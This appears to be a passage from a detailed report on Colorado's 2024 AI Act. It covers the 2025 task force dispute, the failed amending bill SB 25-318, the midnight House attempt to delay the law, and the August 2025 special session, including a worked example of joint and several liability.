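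The associations wanted businesses to have 90 days to cure a violation before the state could sue. The attorney general would first send a notice describing the violation and what the business had to do to fix it. The associations said an earlier version of the 2024 bill had included a chance to cure violations, and that companies acting in good faith should not be punished for technical failures under a new law.

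The coalition, by contrast, wanted to narrow the act's existing defense for companies that found and fixed a violation themselves. The defense would have covered only accidental violations that affected fewer than 100 people and that the company could not have discovered "through reasonable diligence". Read strictly, the last condition would have made the defense almost unusable, because a company had to discover a violation to use it. The drafters may have meant that the company could not have discovered the violation sooner.

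If the 60-person employer had failed to send 200 required notices, the associations' version would have given it 90 days to correct the problem and avoid a lawsuit. Under the coalition's version, the employer would have had no defense because the violation affected more than 100 people. Neither version would have reopened the hiring decisions.

### Trade secrets and appeals

The act let companies withhold trade secrets, but a deployer that did so had to tell the consumer and explain the basis. The three associations argued that some sensitive business information falls outside the legal definition of a trade secret. They wanted the act to protect "other confidential or proprietary information" as well, while still requiring companies to give notice when they withheld something.

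The coalition replied that the original 2024 bill had contained that phrase and that it had been removed as part of a compromise. The coalition feared that a company could label anything confidential, and said it would ask legislators to delete the exemption if they reopened the provision. At the January meeting, members from industry and small business said that disclosure could help competitors and foreign adversaries, and pointed to the recent progress of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Public-interest members answered that the act required limited information to show compliance and did not make companies give secrets to competitors.

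The dispute over appeals was about who should hear them. The associations followed the June letter in proposing to send people to the attorney general instead of the business that had made the decision. A rejected applicant would have learned that AI was a substantial factor in the decision, which system the business had used, and how to report concerns to the state. The associations' text dropped the statement of reasons and apparently the right to correct data. They argued that the attorney general could use the reports to spot trends and choose investigations.

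The coalition wanted to keep human review and give people more useful explanations. It pointed to a Minnesota privacy law under which people can learn what they might have done to get a different result. It said companies that could not explain a system's decisions this way should not use the system. It also objected that the act let a business decide when an appeal was not in the consumer's best interest. BSA left the appeal in place, perhaps because its members' customers would do most of the work of hearing appeals.

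### The start date and the attorney general's rules

The associations proposed moving the law's start date from February 1, 2026 to February 1, 2027. Chamber of Progress' *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), a letter filed for the December 2024 meeting despite its later date, asked for a delay "at a minimum". The coalition's December slides proposed no change to the date. By July 2025, the public-interest groups behind a Consumer Reports summary (2025) were asking legislators to reject any delay.

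The sides also disagreed about the attorney general's power to write rules. The associations wanted to limit it to rules implementing "but not adding to the requirements of" the act, arguing that a broader power might violate the state constitution. The coalition considered the existing power one of the law's strengths.

Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025) reported that Weiser planned to write the rules after legislators had changed the law. The longer the talks lasted, the less time businesses would have between the final rules and the February 2026 start date. Failure to agree on the other provisions therefore strengthened the argument for delaying that date.

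### Why a single amendment was not enough

Many of the provisions that industry wanted to change were compromises. Labor and consumer groups had opposed the original bill. The Public Interest Coalition warned that if those provisions were reopened, it would push for changes in the other direction, so a request to narrow a term was likely to prompt a request to broaden it.

A wider trade might have covered the linked issues of reports to the attorney general and notices to consumers. Suppose the 60-person employer's annual review finds that its software has unlawfully screened out older applicants. The associations wanted to remove the firm's duty to report this to the attorney general, arguing that requiring a company to report its own discrimination may be "legally problematic". They also wanted the attorney general to need reasonable cause to suspect a violation before demanding the firm's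 records.

If legislators made only those two changes, an investigation would usually have to start with a complaint. But under the associations' version of the notice, a rejected applicant would know only that the firm had used AI in the decision and which system it was. Few applicants would have grounds to suspect age bias, so the coalition had good reason to refuse.

It might have accepted the changes in return for the fuller notices it wanted. These would have described which personal characteristics the software measured, how it measured them and why they mattered for the job, and given applicants access to the latest impact assessment results. An applicant who learned that the software considered graduation dates could have complained, and the attorney general might then have had reasonable cause to ask for the records. This would have given the public another way to discover discrimination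 without requiring industry to report itself.

That trade would have required decisions on at least five parts of the act:

- the reporting duties, which legislators would remove;
- the attorney general's power to demand records, which would now require reasonable cause;
- the notices to consumers, which would become more detailed;
- the trade-secret exemption, which could not be so broad that companies withheld the new details;
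- the definition of substantial factor, which could not be so narrow that the employer could decide it owed no notice at all.

The last two were on the task force's list of firm disagreements, so even this supposedly easier compromise depended on progress on the hardest issues. Neither side submitted such a compromise. BSA's redline included half of it by removing the reporting duties and keeping the reasons and appeals, but it also narrowed "substantial factor".

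### What the task force achieved

The task force's report accurately described the dispute, showing legislators which provisions might change with careful drafting and which would need a wider deal. On the issues of firm disagreement, however, the members wrote that they were "unable to make substantive recommendations" and proposed that discussions continue "in the coming weeks and months". They did not name the points of consensus, so a legislator could not have drafted even a minor cleanup bill from the report alone. The report also lacked the numerical measures of discrimination and the recommendations on facial recognition that the statute had called for.

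The report came out on February 3, 2025, with about three months left in the regular session. Rodriguez assured the members that talks would continue and that legislators would eventually amend the act, Byte Back reported, but the task force planned no more hearings. The statute allowed it to keep meeting until September 2027. In 2026, a state office was reviewing whether to keep or abolish it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force* page.

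## The amending bill and the attempted delay of May 2025

Senator Rodriguez and Representative Titone introduced Senate Bill 25-318 on April 28, 2025, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). The task force had reported almost three months earlier, and only nine days of the session remained. To pass in time, the bill had to clear its Senate committee and second reading by Monday, May 5, but the committee did not take it up until that morning.

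### What Senate Bill 25-318 would have changed

The 36-page bill would have amended most sections of the 2024 act. The table compares the act's main provisions with those of the bill as introduced.

| Provision | 2024 act | Senate Bill 25-318 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful differential treatment or impact on the basis of a listed trait | Use of an AI system that results in a violation of existing anti-discrimination law |
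| Duty of reasonable care | On developers and deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after each substantial modification | Before first use and every year, on more topics |
| Notices to consumers | Before a decision, and reasons after an adverse one | The same, with much more detail |
| Appeals | For nearly all adverse decisions | Only for a few kinds of decision |
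| Exemption for smaller deployers | Fewer than 50 employees | Fewer than 500 from January 2027, 250 from April 2028 and 100 from April 2029 |
| Defense for violations that a business fixes itself | No deadline | Seven days from discovery, with further conditions |
| Start | February 1, 2026 | May 1, 2026 for notices, corrections and appeals; January 1, 2027 for most other duties and for enforcement |

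The three business associations had asked legislators to weaken the duty of reasonable care. The bill went further and deleted both the duty and the accompanying presumption. It did not replace them with the ban on discriminatory systems that the Public Interest Coalition wanted, so the attorney general could have enforced the paperwork and notice requirements but not a general duty to avoid discrimination. An applicant rejected by a biased résumé screener would have had to rely on other laws.

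The amending bill's new definition of discrimination referred to other anti-discrimination laws, including the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964. This would not have fully addressed Polis's objection to liability without intent, because some of those laws do not require intent either.

Rodriguez and Titone kept the disputed term "substantial factor" but added a second, higher threshold. A system that was a substantial factor in a decision would still have triggered the notices and the statement of reasons. The risk management program, the impact assessment and the rights to correct data and to appeal would have applied only if the system made the decision or was its "principal basis". "Principal basis" would have meant that the output was used without meaningful human involvement. Meaningful involvement would have required a person who gave the data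 meaningful consideration and had authority to change the outcome.

An employer could have avoided the heavier duties by having a manager study each file. The Public Interest Coalition had warned against tests that companies apply to themselves in secret. The bill's lower threshold for notices would have partly addressed that danger.

Consumer groups would have gained most from the bill's notice requirements. Before each decision, a deployer would have had to name the product and its developer. It would also have had to explain which aspects of a person's life the software evaluated, such as health, reliability or location, how it evaluated them and why they were relevant. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer would have had to list the categories and sources of data that had counted against the person. A deployer that could not make these disclosures accurately could not have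 used the system.

The coalition had asked for much of this in December. The bill would have required fuller notices and ended reports to the attorney general, which came close to the trade that neither side had proposed in the task force. It would have left the trade-secret exemption largely unchanged, and a company that withheld a secret would have had to disclose everything else.

The bill would have kept appeals with the business that made the decision, despite the promise in the June 2024 letter to send them to the attorney general. It would also have eliminated most appeals by allowing them only if the decision rested on incorrect data or on unlawful information or inferences, and was neither "time-limited" nor "competitive". The bill's example of a competitive decision was a decision about a job with no openings left, so most rejected applicants would have had no appeal once the employer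 had filled the post.

### Seven days to fix a violation

The associations had wanted 90 days to cure a violation before the state could sue. The bill instead would have limited the 2024 act's affirmative defense to companies that cured a violation within seven days of discovering it. A company would also have had to show that the violation was inadvertent, affected fewer than 1,000 consumers and did not result from negligence.

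The limit of 1,000 was more generous than the 100 the coalition had proposed, but the conditions together made the defense narrower than under the existing law. A company that found an error in its notices, for example, would have had seven days to correct it, possibly with help from an outside vendor.

### Relief for developers, and some new burdens

The bill treated makers of general-purpose AI more favorably. It exempted those who released a system with open model weights, meaning that anyone could freely copy and modify the numerical parameters that determine its output. From January 2027 it also exempted developers who did not promote a system for consequential decisions, or whose contracts forbade customers to use it for them. This would have helped Logan Cerkovnik, the Denver founder who had worried about customers misusing a general language model. But because a developer had to meet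 only one of these two conditions, a company could apparently have advertised a chatbot for screening job applicants and still avoided a developer's duties by prohibiting that use in its terms of service.

The bill would have temporarily exempted developers from the detailed documentation and the website statement if they had raised less than $10 million from investors, earned less than $5 million a year and been in business for less than five years. The exemption also required that their customers make no more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year with the product, a cap that would have fallen to 2,500 by 2029.

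Some changes would have made the law stricter for industry. The bill would have treated anyone who modified a system used in consequential decisions as a developer, even if the change created no new risk of discrimination. It would also have replaced exemptions for certain federally approved systems and some health care recommendations with narrower ones. Impact assessments would have had to cover possible violations of labor and privacy law as well as discrimination.

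### The 60-person employer under the bill

The bill would have removed nearly every duty until 2030 for the firm with 60 employees that buys software to rank job applicants. A separate exemption would have covered software that a deployer used solely to recruit and hire people from outside the company. It would have applied to employers of any size from April 2026, those with fewer than 500 employees from April 2027, those with fewer than 250 from April 2029, and only those with fewer than 15 from April 2030.

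During the exemption, the firm would have had none of the act's special duties on deployers, including the duty to give notices. It would only have had to use the software as the vendor intended, keep its own data from being used to train the software further, and give applicants access to any adequate impact assessment the vendor had supplied. In the earlier example of 300 applicants for five posts, it would not have had to provide any of the 295 statements of reasons before April 2030.

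After that date, the firm would have had to send all 295 in the fuller form. Because it had fewer than 100 employees, it could still have avoided the risk program, the website statement, corrections and appeals if nobody had trained the software on the firm's data. It would not have needed an impact assessment either, at least if a manager gave the applications real consideration and could overrule the ranking.

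The hiring exemption covered only external candidates, so a firm that used the same software to choose whom to promote would have had to provide notices and reasons from May 1, 2026. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and that power began in January 2027, so nobody could have penalized the firm for failing to provide them during the first eight months.

The declining thresholds were a compromise that gave employers broad relief at once and consumer groups wider coverage later, unless a future legislature extended the relief. The final figure of 15 employees matched the federal threshold for job discrimination claims, which the coalition had cited. The schedule also showed signs of haste. Each stage ended "before March 31" and the next began on April 1, so read literally, the exemption lapsed for a day at each change.

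### Fifty-one minutes in committee

The Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee heard the bill on May 5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). Rodriguez opened the hearing by handing out a strike-below amendment, L.017. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that he planned for the law to take effect on April 14, 2026. That was ten weeks after the existing date but well before the January 2027 date the introduced bill had set for most duties.

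Nine witnesses testified, and none supported the bill. Five opposed it, four representing the Colorado Technology Association and one the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Three wanted amendments: Ruthie Barko of TechNet, Nathan Trail of the Information Technology Industry Council (a national trade group), and Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association. Kjersten Forseth of the state AFL-CIO was neutral, though the federation had opposed the original bill in 2024. The groups that had argued the consumer side in the task force, such as CDT and Consumer Reports, are not on the witness list.

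At 12:10 p.m. Senator Baisley, a Republican who had served on the task force, presented his own amendment, L.014. The official summary records that Baisley explained it but does not describe its contents. The committee's three Republicans voted for it and its four Democrats against. Rodriguez then moved to postpone the bill indefinitely. The motion passed 5 to 2 at 12:15 p.m., 51 minutes after Rodriguez had introduced the bill, with Senator Liston, a Republican, joining the Democrats.

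The four Democrats who had just defeated Baisley's amendment could have sent the bill to the full Senate without Republican votes. They could also have reduced it to a change of date, which would have given the technology association the delay it was asking for. But a long delay with no other changes would have removed the main pressure on industry to compromise and given consumer groups nothing. Rodriguez killed the bill instead, which left the whole 2024 act to take effect on February 1.

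Rodriguez gave The Colorado Sun a simpler explanation: "both sides were not happy with the bill". The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) described him as frustrated that business and consumer advocates could not agree. The short delay in L.017 had not won over the technology association, and no other text was ready.

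### Had industry got 90 percent of what it wanted?

Forseth told the committee, "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted", and blamed the failure on technology companies that could not agree among themselves. The figure was rhetorical, but readers can compare it with the about twelve main requests that the three business associations had made in December.

The introduced bill met or exceeded four of these requests. It tied discrimination to existing law, removed the duty of care, ended reports to the attorney general and required no more than one impact assessment a year once a system was in use. It partly met three others by delaying most duties, restricting appeals and exempting some office software. It did not meet five: a 90-day period to cure violations, protection for confidential information beyond trade secrets, a narrower list of employment decisions, limits on the attorney general's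 rules, and a requirement that the state have reasonable cause before demanding a company's records.

That is closer to half than to 90 percent, though a simple count gives the duty of care the same weight as the list of employment decisions. Industry also had to weigh its gains against the longer notices and the tighter defense, which it had not requested.

Rodriguez asked Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, whether the bill was an improvement. Saunders replied that the association's board had considered the question and would have asked for amendments if it had thought the bill was an improvement. The board therefore opposed a bill that would have repealed the duty it disliked. Colorado was still the only state with such a law, since similar bills had failed elsewhere, and the association wanted the law's start delayed until the end of 2026. Saunders's testimony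 suggests that the association may have opposed the bill because it expected a better one later, though Saunders did not say so.

Seth Sternberg, chief executive of the technology firm Honor and a member of the task force, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch". Companies had had one week to study it. The gap in the exemption schedule and the alternative conditions for general-purpose developers support at least his complaint about the drafting.

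Waller's more specific objection concerned fraud prevention. Banks use software to block suspicious payments, and Waller said credit card fraud had amounted to $275 million the previous year. The bill exempted anti-fraud systems, but only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. It also listed banking transactions among the services it covered and counted the denial of a good or service as an adverse decision. Waller concluded that the law would cover every approved or declined card payment and that banks would have to notify customers whenever they blocked one for suspected fraud.

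That reading was plausible but not certain. A consequential decision still had to have a material legal or similarly significant effect. A declined payment for a cup of coffee would be unlikely to qualify, though a blocked rent payment might. A bank could also have counted as compliant if its regulators' rules required audits, measures against discrimination and notices to customers, but the notice condition was new and would have made the exemption harder to use.

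Other objections had already come up in the task force. McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025) lists complaints that "consequential decision" was still too broad, that the notices were too intrusive, and that the required monitoring was not technically feasible for companies. TechNet and others wanted narrower appeals, more time to cure violations, and clearer conditions under which a company would be safe from enforcement.

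Forseth was right that industry was divided. The technology association wanted the bill defeated, while TechNet and the bankers wanted to change it. Amazon's lobbyist had also registered as "amending", according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). Nobody on the business side could therefore promise Rodriguez that one more concession would end the opposition.

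### Weiser's testimony and the letter of May 5

Attorney General Weiser, who had backed the original bill a year earlier, submitted written testimony against the amending bill as introduced. He called it "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it before the session ended (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*).

Weiser's main proposal was to shift impact assessments from deployers to developers, with an exemption for startups. Deployers would tell people when they used AI in consequential decisions. Weiser argued that AI is hard to separate from ordinary software and that many organizations that adopt it are unprepared to do the assessments. The idea followed the June 2024 letter and had the same weakness, since developers usually cannot see how customers use their products.

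The attorney general also worried that the bill's duties for deployers would apply to so many organizations that they would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for the Department of Law. The nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that the bill would slightly reduce the department's workload. Both statements can be true because the fiscal note compared the bill with the 2024 act, which placed an even heavier burden on the department.

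The same analysts expected the bill to save the state about $72,000 in its first year. Legislators had budgeted money and half a staff position for the courts to comply with the 2024 act, and the bill would have made clear that the probation service's computer systems were not high-risk.

The bill's end seems to have surprised Polis, who told The Colorado Sun that afternoon, "I don't have an update on it yet". Later that day he sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the act until January 2027. Weiser, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed it. All six signers were Democrats, like Rodriguez and Titone, and Weiser and Bennet were running to succeed Polis as governor.

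The signers wrote that a pause would let consumer advocates, businesses and other states work on a "balanced, future-ready framework". They proposed no terms for the framework. They had failed to reach agreement in the eleven months since the letter of June 2024 and were asking for time to negotiate.

By then it was too late for a new bill. Rodriguez's bill would have needed two votes in the Senate that Monday, and the Senate had moved on to other matters. The House finished work at about 5 p.m. Anyone who wanted a delay had to find a bill already moving through the legislature whose title was broad enough to cover artificial intelligence.

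### The other bill

There was one such bill, Senate Bill 25-322, which Rodriguez's committee had taken up 40 seconds after the vote to kill Senate Bill 25-318. Its title was *Concerning the Management of Consumer Protection Claims by the Attorney General* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025). As introduced on May 2, it mainly exempted certain information technology equipment from Colorado's right-to-repair law. It also clarified the attorney general's role in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other.

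The committee removed the right-to-repair exemption and approved the rest of the bill 7 to 0, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-322* (2025). The Senate completed second reading the same day. The amended bill was a short, uncontroversial measure about lawsuits, but its title still mentioned consumer protection and the attorney general. The 2024 act was a consumer protection law that only the attorney general could enforce, so delaying it arguably fitted the bill's title.

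On Tuesday, May 6, Senator Jeff Bridges, the bill's sponsor, moved to close that opening with *Senate Floor Amendment* (Bridges, 2025), which limited the title to claims "in relation to discovery requests". The Senate adopted the change by 19 votes to 16 and then passed the bill 35 to 0, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025). A technical change of title would not normally divide senators who all supported the bill, so both sides had probably noticed by then that the broader title could be used to delay the AI Act.

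The House Finance Committee voted 11 to 2 at 4:28 p.m. to send the bill to the full House. Titone, a committee member, made the motion. Representatives William Lindstedt and Yara Zokaie, who would be on opposite sides of the fight that night, also sat on the committee. The committee did not amend the bill. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) says the committee expanded the bill's title, but the official record shows that the Senate made that change.

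### The last ninety minutes of May 6

Tuesday was day 119 of the 120-day session, so the House had to complete second reading of the bill by midnight.

At about 10:20 p.m., Majority Leader Monica Duran won permission to limit debate to one hour. Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025), a reprint of a *Denver Post* report, called this an unusual step that leaders normally reserve for highly partisan bills. In the preceding hours, several technology organizations, including IBM and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition, had registered an official interest in the bill.

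About ten minutes later Lindstedt, a Democrat, offered the amendment to delay the 2024 act. Colorado Politics attributed it to Representative Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor, but the amendment's text and two other news accounts name Lindstedt. Bird spoke in favor of the amendment.

*House Floor Amendment* (Lindstedt, 2025) moved nearly everything in the act to January 1, 2027, including the duty of care, the impact assessments and the notices about consequential decisions. It also restored the bill's original, broader title. The duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system stayed at February 1, 2026, but the amendment added that this notice must say the system "is the principal basis for a consequential decision". Read literally, this would have required a shop whose chatbot answered questions about opening hours to tell customers that the chatbot was making important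 decisions about them. The drafters presumably meant to require the extra statement only when it was true.

Lindstedt argued that "cooler heads must prevail", that school districts and businesses were asking for more time, and that legislators might otherwise have to return for a special session. Titone replied that companies had already had a year to prepare and that a delay would only lead to more delays. Titone also said that companies would try to repeal the law if they got more time.

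Titone instead proposed a new start date of April 14, 2026. All the proposed dates allowed some further negotiation, but they would have created different incentives.

| Start date | Time for legislators to act in the 2026 session, which opened January 14 |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2026 (existing law) | 18 days |
| April 14, 2026 (Titone) | Three months, with the law starting while the session was still under way |
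| January 1, 2027 (Lindstedt) | The whole session, and more than seven months after it |

With the April date, businesses would still have faced a deadline while legislators bargained, but the 2027 date would have left them time to seek another delay if the session ended without a deal. The House rejected Titone's amendment and accepted Lindstedt's. It also adopted one from Zokaie, a Democrat from Fort Collins, that replaced the bill's safety clause with a petition clause, which would have opened the delay to a referendum.

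Debate ended after 11:30 p.m., and the House approved the amended bill on a voice vote. The House had acted as a "committee of the whole", a committee of all its members that handles second reading, and it still had to adopt that committee's report in a recorded vote. Before that vote, members can move to amend the report and so reverse what they have just done.

Duran's motion to cut off such amendments and vote at once failed, 30 to 34. Zokaie then moved to change the report to show that the bill had lost (Colorado General Assembly, *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole*, 2025). That motion failed, 18 to 46, and a second failed, 12 to 52.

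These votes show that the delay did not fail for lack of support in the House. At least 15 of the 34 members who voted against cutting off amendments also voted against killing the bill. Some may have objected to silencing a colleague after leaders had already limited debate. Oddly, Majority Leader Duran was among the 18 who supported Zokaie's first motion, according to FastDemocracy. Duran may have done so because more than a dozen other bills were waiting.

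Titone was speaking slowly on a third motion as midnight approached. Speaker Julie McCluskie explained the next day that if the House had still been meeting when day 120 began, adjourning would have ended its business for the session and killed every pending bill. To avoid this, Duran interrupted Titone at 11:59 p.m. and asked to carry the remaining business over to Wednesday. The House saved the other bills, but Senate Bill 25-322 had not finished second reading and could no longer pass.

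A few more minutes would have kept the delay alive, but it might still have failed on Wednesday because the Senate would have had to accept Lindstedt's amendment after third reading in the House. Rodriguez was the Senate majority leader, and 19 senators had voted that same day to narrow the title. The discovery provisions failed along with the delay, so Weiser's department lost a measure that the Senate had passed unanimously.

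House Republicans protested on Wednesday against the way the leadership had cut off Titone, calling it "a hostile eviction", and the House voted 63 to 1 to print the protest in its journal. Titone suggested that the task force resume meeting so that a new bill would be ready when the next session opened in January. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Historic AI Law Survives Without Delay (So Far)* (2025) reported that technology groups wanted a faster remedy and had urged Polis to call a special session. It advised businesses to begin their impact assessments without waiting for one.

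## The August 2025 special session and the move to June 30, 2026

Technology groups had been asking Polis for a special session on AI since May. He had grounds to call one after President Donald Trump signed H.R. 1, a federal tax and spending act, on July 4, 2025. Colorado calculates its income tax from federal taxable income and adopts most federal changes automatically, so the act immediately reduced state revenue and left a shortfall in a budget that had balanced in April. By July 23, Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Gov. Polis Eyes Special Session To Water Down AI Law* (2025) had noted that a session on the budget would also let the governor reopen the AI law.

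Polis (2025) issued the *Call for the First Extraordinary Session of the Seventy-Fifth General Assembly* on August 6, putting the deficit at $783 million and summoning legislators for August 21. He linked AI to the budget by citing the cost of compliance, which he estimated at nearly $5 million a year for state agencies alone. Of the eleven subjects in the call, seven were fiscal, three concerned health care and food, and the last was AI. The AI item allowed bills on "adjustments and reductions to the fiscal and implementation impacts" of the 2024 act, whether those impacts fell on businesses or on state and local governments.

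That wording favored people who wanted a less strict law. A bill to let individuals sue, for example, would have been hard to describe as reducing the act's impact on business. Within those limits, legislators could simplify the act, postpone it or arguably repeal it. Polis asked them to make the act simpler and cheaper, and to consider giving businesses more time.

Senator Rodriguez had not wanted the AI law included in the call for the special session. He said in KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) that he had been ready to negotiate all summer and bring a bill in January, and he warned that reaching a deal in a few days would be very difficult.

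### Four bills on the first day

Members introduced four AI bills. Senate Bill 25B-008 and House Bill 25B-1008 are easy to confuse, but they had different sponsors and contents.

| Bill and lead sponsors | What it would have kept or added | What it would have removed or delayed | Backers and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 25B-004: Senator Rodriguez, Representatives Titone and Bacon | Notices to people, documentation from developers, correction of wrong data; new joint liability for developers and deployers | The duty of reasonable care, impact assessments, risk programs and appeals | Labor, consumer, disability and civil liberties groups; became a delay and passed |
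| Senate Bill 25B-008: Senator Baisley | A statement that existing protections apply whatever technology a business uses | The whole 2024 act | Senate Republicans; died in committee on August 21 |
| House Bill 25B-1008: Representatives Lindstedt and Carter, Senators Amabile and Frizell | A duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI; enforcement under existing consumer protection law | Nearly everything else in the 2024 act | Technology industry; became a delay and did not pass |
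| House Bill 25B-1009 | The 2024 act's rules for decisions about employment or public safety | Coverage of lending, housing, health care and other fields; a later start | Did not pass |

A bill from Baisley, a Republican, would have repealed the 2024 act's standards and affirmed existing protections from January 1, 2026, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-008* (2025). Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025) shows that a Senate committee voted 3 to 2 against advancing the bill, then postponed it indefinitely.

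House Bill 25B-1008 had more support, with three Democrats and a Republican as its lead sponsors. One of them, Lindstedt, had led the attempt in May to delay the AI Act. According to Open States' *HB 25B-1008* (2025), the bill would have let the attorney general use the Colorado Consumer Protection Act against developers and deployers whose AI systems violated that law. Kiowa County Press (2025) reported that the bill would also have made the use of AI a basis for liability under the state's anti-discrimination law. But it would not have given rejected applicants a statement of reasons or an appeal.

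The fourth bill would have kept the structure of the 2024 act but narrowed its scope. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), it would have redefined "consequential decision" to cover only employment and public safety. Simon's article for business lawyers, *Colorado's AI Act* (2025), adds that the bill contained delays and exemptions.

### The rewrite in Senate Bill 4

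Senate Bill 25B-004 received most of the attention. Its title limited it to "measures effective no later than June 30, 2026," to increase transparency. As introduced, it would have repealed the 2024 act and replaced it with a ten-page "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act."

The rewrite imposed fewer duties on businesses but covered more of them. It removed the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for impact assessments, risk management programs, annual reviews and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. It also dropped the "substantial factor" test and the exemption for small deployers. It applied to systems used to "assist, inform, or replace" human decisions in the same eight fields as before. The quoted phrase resembled the California wording that the Public Interest Coalition had recommended to the task force. A developer would have had to tell its customers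 whether the system risked violating consumer protection or anti-discrimination law, and what it had done to reduce that risk.

The main new burden on deployers was having to explain their use of a system. Before using a system on somebody, a deployer would have had to name the developer, the product and its version number, and the stage of the decision at which it would use the system. Within 30 days afterward, it would have had to list the types and sources of personal information involved and the 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced the output. The bill's definition of these characteristics included a person's reliability, behavior, location and economic situation, and inferences drawn from a group the person belonged to.

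The 60-person employer with 300 applicants for five posts could have had to produce 300 lists with up to 6,000 entries in total, because the duty applied to everyone affected, not only to people who were turned down. In return, the firm would not have had to carry out the assessments or run the risk program. It would also have had to let applicants see and correct their data, but it would not have had to hear appeals.

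The Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee took up the bill at 11:42 a.m. on August 21, less than two hours after the session was due to open. Twenty-six of the 45 witnesses supported it, according to the committee's record (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary For SB25B-004*, 2025). No witness had supported Rodriguez's amending bill in May. The August supporters included representatives of AARP, the state AFL-CIO, the ACLU, Consumer Reports and several disability groups. Fourteen witnesses wanted amendments, including representatives of TechNet, the Colorado Chamber, the Colorado Technology Association, the governor's technology office and the state economic development office. Three opposed the bill and two were neutral. The committee's four Democrats outvoted its three Republicans to advance the bill.

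Many consumer and labor groups supported a bill that would have repealed the duty of care and the impact assessments. They may have expected more from fuller explanations and shared liability than from paperwork that mostly stayed inside companies.

The committee's amendments addressed some of the objections from May. Banks had feared having to send a notice for every declined card payment. The amended text excluded individual account transactions and much of the banks' anti-fraud software, and let insured banks combine a month's decisions in one notice. Public bodies could skip the lists if people could get the same information through an open records request. The committee also exempted developers who let anyone use, study and modify every component of a system. Coverage extended beyond systems with a large role in a decision, since information now had to be only a "contributing factor".

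On Sunday, August 24, the Senate Appropriations Committee moved the disclosure dates from February 1 to May 1, 2026, and exempted probation tools that the courts already used. It also added about $2.7 million in appropriations for state agencies, although the session had been called to close a deficit. The measure advanced 4 to 3, with Amabile, a Senate sponsor of the rival House bill, and the two Republicans opposed (Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025)).

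Later that day Rodriguez dropped the list of 20 characteristics in an amendment printed in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025). Instead of providing a list automatically, the deployer would have told people how to request one. Anyone who asked within 90 days would have received a description of the characteristics that had most influenced the output, along with their sources. This would have greatly reduced an employer's work, since it would have had to answer only the applicants who asked. But applicants who did not suspect a problem would probably never have learned what the software had considered.

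### The deal of August 24

By Sunday night, senior Democrats were telling colleagues they had the framework of a deal. KUNC reported that the deal included consumer advocates, part of the technology industry and others. Rodriguez later described the participants as business, consumer advocates, labor and educators.

This alliance differed from the one in the task force, where business groups had mostly negotiated together against consumer and labor groups. The rewrite divided buyers of AI systems from sellers. If the seller of a faulty product had to share the cost of a lawsuit, the school district or small employer that bought it would save whatever the seller paid. That probably explains part of the alliance, and it also explains why the agreement was fragile.

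The deal collapsed on Monday morning, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be when a system led to discrimination. On the Senate floor, Rodriguez said that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability".

### How joint and several liability would have worked

Senate Bill 4 would have made the developer and the deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation of law "facilitated by" the deployer's use of the system. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole award from any one defendant, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. The bill would have departed from Colorado's usual rule, under which each defendant in a civil case generally pays only for its own percentage of the fault.

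Suppose the 60-person firm's ranking software unlawfully screens out older applicants and a court awards them $1 million. The applicants would have to sue under another law, such as the one against employment discrimination, because the bill gave individuals no right to sue under it. The jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer and 40 percent to the firm. The firm can pay only $100,000 before it runs out of money.

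| Rule | Developer pays | Employer pays | Applicants receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Joint and several liability without a safe harbor | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability when the developer qualifies for a safe harbor | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A safe harbor is a set of conditions under which a company escapes liability. The last row is based on the assumptions that the firm used the software for a purpose the developer had forbidden and that the developer is not liable for its own actions.

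In the second row, the developer pays $300,000 more than its share. It could try to recover the excess from the firm, but the firm has no money left. If the firm were solvent, the applicants could still collect the full $1 million from the developer, which would then have to pursue the firm for $400,000. Joint and several liability thus shifts the risk of one defendant's insolvency from the injured people to the other defendant.

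The first row may overstate what the applicants would get, because many discrimination laws are directed at employers, landlords and lenders, and may not reach a software vendor. The vendor would then owe nothing under existing rules, and the applicants would get only the firm's $100,000. Under Senate Bill 4, the vendor could have owed the rest. The bill would have changed how defendants split damages, and it could also have made developers liable for violations of laws that had not previously applied to them.

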